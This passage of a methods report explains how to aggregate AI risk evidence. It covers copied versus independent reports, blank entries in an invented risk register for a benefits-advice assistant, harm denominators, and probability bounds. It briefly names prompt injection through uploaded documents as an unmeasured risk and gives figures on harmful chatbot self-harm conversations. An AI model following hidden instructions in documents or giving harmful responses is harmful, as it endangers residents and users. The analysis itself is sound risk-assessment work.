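After ordinary training, eight repetitions of one observation shifted Qwen's answer by an average of 1.01 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), enough to move a 50% estimate to 73% or 27%. With the new method, the shift was 0.09, which would move a 50% estimate by about two percentage points. Phi improved by a similar amount. Errors in responding to new evidence fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi.

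A model could have achieved the first result by ignoring every later report. Huang and colleagues therefore compared responses to pairs of reports with the same author and finding, one a copy and the other a new measurement. On a scale where 1 is the correct difference in response, Qwen went from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi from 0.07 to 0.77. Both models had learned to respond to the stated origin of a report, although not fully.

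The method helped less when the starting probabilities and the observers' records were unlike those in training. Errors in responding to new evidence fell by only 11% to 14%, and the resulting probabilities became slightly less accurate. The method also used 13 versions of each problem in training, while ordinary training used seven, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

The main limitation for a risk assessor is that Huang and colleagues tested only prompts that correctly stated who had copied whom, not prompts where that information was missing or false. Labelling a copy as a new observation will make the model count the same evidence twice, and the reverse error will make it discard new evidence.

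### What to do when nobody knows who copied whom

An assessor who can't trace the reports can publish the result under each assumption. For the break-in, the entry would be "5% if the five reports share one source, 97% if they are independent". As with the $10 million safeguard, a range may be enough for a decision. A regulator who would open an inquiry at 3% can go ahead, while one who needs 50% has to find out more.

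Agreement among the five outlets is a sign of copying, so the assessor should not take the average, which would be 51%. Suppose each outlet would report a break-in half the time if it happened and one time in ten if it did not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 5. If the break-in never happened, five independent outlets would all report it only once in 100,000 cases, but five outlets with one shared source would do so once in ten. If the assessor started with an even chance that the reports shared a source, the probability of the break-in is 5.1%. Even if that chance was 1%, the probability is 26%, far below 97%. To report something close to 97%, the assessor needs strong evidence that the sources are separate.

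When reports estimate the same quantity, a cautious engineering method called *covariance intersection* can combine them without overstating the precision of the result, however correlated the reports are. Bara recommends methods of this kind when the dependence is unknown. For a single number, such as the yearly damage from an attack, the combined estimate is treated as no more precise than the most precise report.

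A method that is cautious about evidence can still understate risk. If five reports of harm really are independent, counting them as one makes the system look safer than it is. This is another reason to publish both results, not just the lower one.

Tracing the reports is usually better still. The assessor can look for the earliest report, find out from each author who saw the logs or the damage first-hand, and record the answers. A second independent source raises the probability of the break-in from 5% to 20%, which no number of extra copies could do. Different sources may still share a cause of error, for instance if two companies rely on the same faulty monitoring tool, and people who gain from appearing independent may hide what they copied. An assessor who finds no link between two reports should therefore write "no shared source found" and say where they looked.

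## What unmeasured risks do to a total

Suppose a public agency plans to introduce an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits and drafts letters for staff. The director wants to know how much the assistant's failures could cost the agency and residents each year. A risk team lists ten risks and labels the evidence on each. The figures in this example are invented.

| Risk | Label | Expected cost per year |
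|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that the agency has to correct | Quantified | €40,000 |
| Drafts that staff have to rewrite | Quantified | €25,000 |
| Complaints about the assistant | Quantified | €10,000 |
| Outages | Quantified | €5,000 |
| Residents who give up valid claims after a discouraging answer | Evidenced but unquantified | Blank |
| Worse answers in minority languages | Evidenced but unquantified | Blank |
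| Leaks of personal data | Evidenced but unquantified | Blank |
| Instructions hidden in uploaded documents | Unknown | Blank |
| Staff who stop checking the drafts | Unknown | Blank |
| Unauthorised payments | Not applicable (the assistant has no payment tool) | Blank |

The director's total depends mostly on what the team does with the blanks:

| Treatment of the blanks | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
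| Count them as zero | 40,000 + 25,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 | €80,000 |
| Fill the five applicable blanks with the average | 80,000 + 5 × 20,000 | €180,000 |
| Fill all six blanks with the average | 80,000 + 6 × 20,000 | €200,000 |
| Let each applicable blank cost up to €100,000 | 80,000 + 5 × (0 to 100,000) | €80,000 to €580,000 |

A spreadsheet gives €80,000 by default because its sum function skips empty cells. Filling the blanks with the average assumes that the unmeasured risks resemble the measured ones. The total also depends on which average is used. Using the median of the four figures, €17,500, instead of the mean, €20,000, would give a total of €167,500. Filling all six blanks is a mistake, because it adds €20,000 a year for payments the assistant cannot make.

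The range is the most cautious option, but its upper end is only as reliable as the €100,000 limit. The team could defend that limit if, say, residents use the assistant for 500 claims a year and can't lose more than €200 on any of them. Without a reason like this, the limit is a guess. One large blank can also make up most of the range. If a data leak could cost €5 million a year and the other four limits stayed the same, the top of the range would be €5.48 million.

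Asking experts to rate an unmeasured risk doesn't always produce a usable answer either. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel about harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten areas of harm on their severity scale covered it, so they told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their figures and warned readers that the low scores didn't mean the risk was unimportant. In the four-label scheme, the entry would be "unknown", even though the experts had supplied numbers.

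### When is €80,000 a lower bound?

The €80,000 is a lower bound on the expected yearly cost only if none of the blanks is negative. One could be negative because the team should compare the assistant with what would happen without it, a difference Srivastava calls *incremental loss*. If the agency's staff currently give worse answers in minority languages than the assistant does, that blank is a saving, and the total could be below €80,000.

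Adding the four measured figures may also count the same money twice. For example, the cost of complaints may include staff hours spent correcting wrong advice, which the team has already counted under wrong advice. If the overlap is unknown, Srivastava's bounds put the combined cost between the largest single figure and the sum of all four, which for this register are €40,000 and €80,000.

Finally, the figures themselves must not be too high. If each is a best estimate that could be double the true cost, the team can only be sure of €40,000, even without overlap. The most defensible lower bound is the sum of the low ends of the four estimates, after removing any overlap. This bound applies to the average year, and an actual year could cost less.

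### Coverage is not a share of the risk

*Coverage* is the share of applicable questions that have a quantified answer. The register has nine applicable questions and four figures, so its coverage is 4 of 9, or 44%. The share of the risk that the team has measured may be different, because it depends on the five blanks. It is 100% if the blanks turn out to cost nothing, but only 14% if each costs €100,000.

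Coverage also depends on how finely the team divides its questions. If it split the question about wrong advice into four, one for each type of benefit, and gave each its own figure, coverage would rise to 7 of 12, or 58%, but the team would know nothing new about the five gaps.

Relabelling has a similar effect. If the team changed both unknowns to "not applicable", coverage would rise to 4 of 7, or 57%, and the top of the range would fall from €580,000 to €380,000, without any new evidence. A director who saw only these two figures would think the assistant had become better understood and safer. To prevent this, the agency should publish the number of entries under each label and the reason for every exemption.

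### Why the blanks are rarely random

An average is not a reasonable way to fill the blanks, because teams measure the risks that are easy to measure rather than a random selection. Servers log outages, and staff record the hours they spend rewriting letters. A resident who gives up a valid claim may leave no record, although losing a benefit could cost that person thousands of euros.

Public records of AI harm have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in an incident database. Someone must be able to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half of the harms that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2% of all harms would appear in the database. Even if 90% got through each stage, only about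 53% would appear.

Recorded harms are a biased sample. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with money and a public voice are the most likely to be recorded, while slow harms spread over many people are among the least likely. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

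Rare, expensive events are also hard to measure. Suppose a major data leak would cost the agency €5 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected cost is €100,000 a year, more than the four measured risks combined. But there is a 94% chance that three years of records would include no such leak, and an estimate based only on those records would then put the cost at zero.

Some risks have no figure because everyone reasonably thinks they are too small to study. The team should therefore record why each entry is blank. An entry left blank because nobody thought the risk was worth measuring suggests a smaller harm than one left blank because the people affected would not know they had been harmed.

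### Counting harms without counting opportunities

Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that even well-documented harms often lack a rate because nobody knows the denominator, which is the number of opportunities for harm. Without it, a rise in reports may only reflect wider use or better reporting.

The choice of denominator can change the rate a great deal. Santoro considers three for AI in hospitals: model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records 20 harmed patients, a million outputs, 50,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters. The rate is 0.002% per output, 0.04% per decision or 0.2% per encounter, so the highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. Even a well-measured rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm without a comparison with care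 that did not involve AI.

In hiring, the missing figure is the number of decisions. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. The estimate shows that the software is widespread, but not how many candidates it has screened out. Employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, and the companies that sell the software don't report screening volumes.

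Santoro also wants denominators broken down by group, because an overall rate can hide a problem. Suppose the agency's assistant gives wrong answers in 2% of conversations in the main language and 20% of conversations in minority languages. If minority languages account for 5% of conversations, the overall error rate is only 2.9%. The agency may have many examples of wrong answers in minority languages but no error rate for them, because it does not log the language of each conversation. Logging it could let the agency quantify the entry.

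The numerator, the count of incidents, can also be incomplete. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that California officials judged the Hugging Face intrusion to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A regulator who counted only mandatory reports would therefore have missed one of the best-known AI incidents of the year. The brief recommends that reporting rules also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

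### Estimating harm and exposure separately

The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose tries to work around these gaps by estimating harm and *exposure*, their term for the denominator, in two consecutive periods. (Santoro advised a project run by several of the organisations behind the framework, so the two sources aren't independent on this subject.) Each estimate belongs to one of four evidence tiers:

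- *Tier 1* is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports to a regulator.
- *Tier 2* is an estimate that combines partial sources.
- *Tier 3* is a plausible range from experts.
- *Tier 4* is abstention.

If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. The framework sorts cases into four categories by their trends in exposure and harm per use. A case is "escalating" if both are rising and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use falls, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per use rises. If either trend is too uncertain, the case is "unclassifiable".

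The data on self-driving cars are unusually good. US companies reported 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5.

The mileage for 2025 is partly a guess. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the figures of one company, Waymo, using the average of its shares of the industry's miles (about 49%) and crash reports (68%). Using 49% alone would give a rate of roughly 4.4, and using 68% alone roughly 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

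Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows that the risk per use can fall while total harm rises. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the number of conversations in which users sought support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%. The framework classifies the case as "mitigating" with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

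These probabilities may understate how well the estimates support the trend. The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. An error in exposure would therefore affect both numbers and largely cancel out of the rate. The assumption that other chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT is a more serious weakness, and the simulation does not test it separately.

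The lower bounds that the framework takes from incident databases can be very unstable. For the chatbot question, a language model that read the entries in the AI Incident Database counted two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described general patterns rather than individual cases. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the count for 2025 was between 23 and 970,166 victims. An assessor who copied only the upper figure would treat a loose reading of news reports as a measurement.

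Sometimes the evidence supports no estimate. In the database's entries for 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found between 15 and 71 wrongful arrests caused by facial-recognition errors. For comparison, they had a figure of about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years, but state and local police conduct most facial-recognition searches, and nobody systematically counts them. The case is unclassifiable, even though the wrongful arrests are well documented.

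An overall classification gets the confidence level of its weakest estimate. This makes sense for a rate, because a bad numerator or denominator can ruin it, but in a sum an error matters in proportion to its size. If outages cost twice the agency's estimate, the total would rise by €5,000, while the same relative error in the cost of wrong advice would add €40,000. The team should therefore check the largest figures first.

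### Adding up probabilities

Some readers want to know the chance that at least one harm will happen. The Delphi panel gave 18 domains of AI risk an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. If each domain had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one would be about 85%.

If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each risk would cause a catastrophe in ten. If all 18 risks cause catastrophes in the same ten futures, the chance of at least one is 10%. But if ten of the risks cause catastrophes in separate sets of ten futures, they cover all 100, and a catastrophe is certain regardless of the other eight risks.

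The same reasoning gives limits for any set of risks:

largest single probability ≤ chance of at least one ≤ sum of the probabilities, or 100% if the sum is higher

The chance that at least one risk occurs can't be below the largest single probability, because it includes every future in which the most likely risk occurs. It can't be above the sum of the probabilities, because the sum counts every future in which any of the risks occurs at least once. These limits go back to the mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) cites Boole's work of 1854 and Fréchet's of 1935.

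Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, partly because catastrophes in different domains are likely to be correlated. If they tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is generally lower than the 85% that would apply if the risks were independent.

The domains also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". MIT's definition of "power centralization" includes increased inequality, which also has its own domain. "Competitive dynamics" concerns developers who release unsafe systems in a race, so much of its harm would come through other domains. Compounding all these probabilities could count the same catastrophe two or three times.

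Averaging the experts' estimates before combining the risks can also overstate the total. Suppose half the experts gave each of the 18 risks a 0% chance and the other half gave each a 20% chance. The average for every risk would be 10%, and combining those averages as independent risks would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If each expert combined their own estimates first, also assuming independence, the first half would get 0% and the second half about 98%, for an average of 49%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and a different panel rated each domain.

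The published average from the panel on dangerous capabilities was 21.5% for that domain alone, so the panel's average for "at least one catastrophe" would have to be at least that high to be consistent.

Assuming independence can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the hidden instructions in uploaded documents and a staff member misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of the instructions get past both. But if the staff member tends to miss the same instructions as the filter, as many as 10% could get past both. Srivastava recommends using the full range, from 0% to 10%, unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

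### A distribution, a partial total or no total?

Expected costs are easier to combine than probabilities because they can be added whether or not the risks are related, as long as nobody counts a loss twice. But an expected cost is a poor guide to losses in a bad year. If two risks each have a 10% chance of costing €100,000 in a given year, the expected total is always €20,000. The chance of losing the full €200,000 is 10% if they always occur together, 1% if they are independent and zero if they never coincide.

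The most informative format is a distribution of the total cost, which can show both the average and the chance of a very bad year. The agency would have to choose a distribution for each blank to produce one. Suppose it treats every cost from €0 to €100,000 as equally likely for each of the five blanks. The expected total is then €330,000. If the blanks are independent, there is a 90% chance that the total is between about €223,000 and €437,000. If they rise and fall together, that range is €105,000 to €555,000.

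The expected total also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the team thinks each cost is between €1,000 and €100,000 and treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the expected total falls to about €187,000. None of these results adds evidence about the five blanks, but a reader who saw only a smooth curve with a 90% interval could not tell.

Specialists have methods for combining risks without inventing a relationship between them. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) summarises several. A recent one, in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), divides the distribution of each input into slices with known probabilities. It then finds the lowest and highest results among all the ways of combining the slices that preserve those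 probabilities. This removes the need to guess how the risks are related, but someone still has to supply a distribution, or bounds on one, for each risk, and nobody can do that for the agency's unknowns.

The uncertainty is greatest for extreme losses. Financial analysts often report the *value at risk*, a loss that the total exceeds only in, say, the worst 5% of cases, or the *expected shortfall*, the average loss in those cases. According to *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025), assumptions about dependence affect both measures significantly. Srivastava would report such figures only where the team can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise, the team should describe a severe but plausible scenario, which needs no probability, and check whether the agency could withstand it. A useful scenario would be the assistant giving every resident the same wrong advice for a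 month.

At the other extreme, the agency could publish no total. R-BED forms no composite score and does not convert non-monetary harms into money. This avoids a misleading headline figure, and it is right for harms such as discrimination, where a euro figure would omit much of what matters, and for cases where a blank has no defensible upper limit. But a director with a budget will probably add up the figures in the register anyway and get €80,000, with no warning attached.

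A partial total with graded gaps is the best default for this register. It adds up the measured costs, gives a range for the whole and lists each gap with an evidence grade. The agency can still publish a distribution for the four measured risks if it has the data. The main danger is that someone will quote the partial total as if it were complete, so the range should be in the same sentence as the total.

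The partial total may be enough for a decision. If the agency can tolerate an expected cost of €600,000 a year, the whole range is acceptable. If it can tolerate only €50,000, the measured costs already rule the assistant out, provided €80,000 is a true lower bound. If the limit is €300,000, the team has to narrow the range and should start with the blanks that could cost the most.

A model summary for the director could read:

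> The four measured risks, out of nine that apply, have an expected cost of €80,000 a year. If each of the five unmeasured risks costs between €0 and €100,000 a year, the expected total is between €80,000 and €580,000 a year. There is evidence of abandoned claims, worse answers in minority languages and data leaks, but no figure for these harms. The risks from hidden instructions and unchecked drafts are unknown. The question about unauthorised payments does not apply because the assistant has no payment tool.

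The full register would contain the evidence grades, the reasons for the €100,000 limits and the date of each figure. The summary assumes that the team has removed any overlap between the measured costs and that none of the blanks is a saving.

Later versions should separate changes in the risk from changes in the evidence. If the team finds next year that data leaks cost €60,000 a year, the partial total will rise to €140,000, coverage will rise to 5 of 9, and the range will narrow to between €140,000 and €540,000. Someone who compared only the partial totals would see a 75% increase, although the assistant may be no more dangerous than before. If the agency rewards teams for low totals, they have a reason to leave risks unmeasured.
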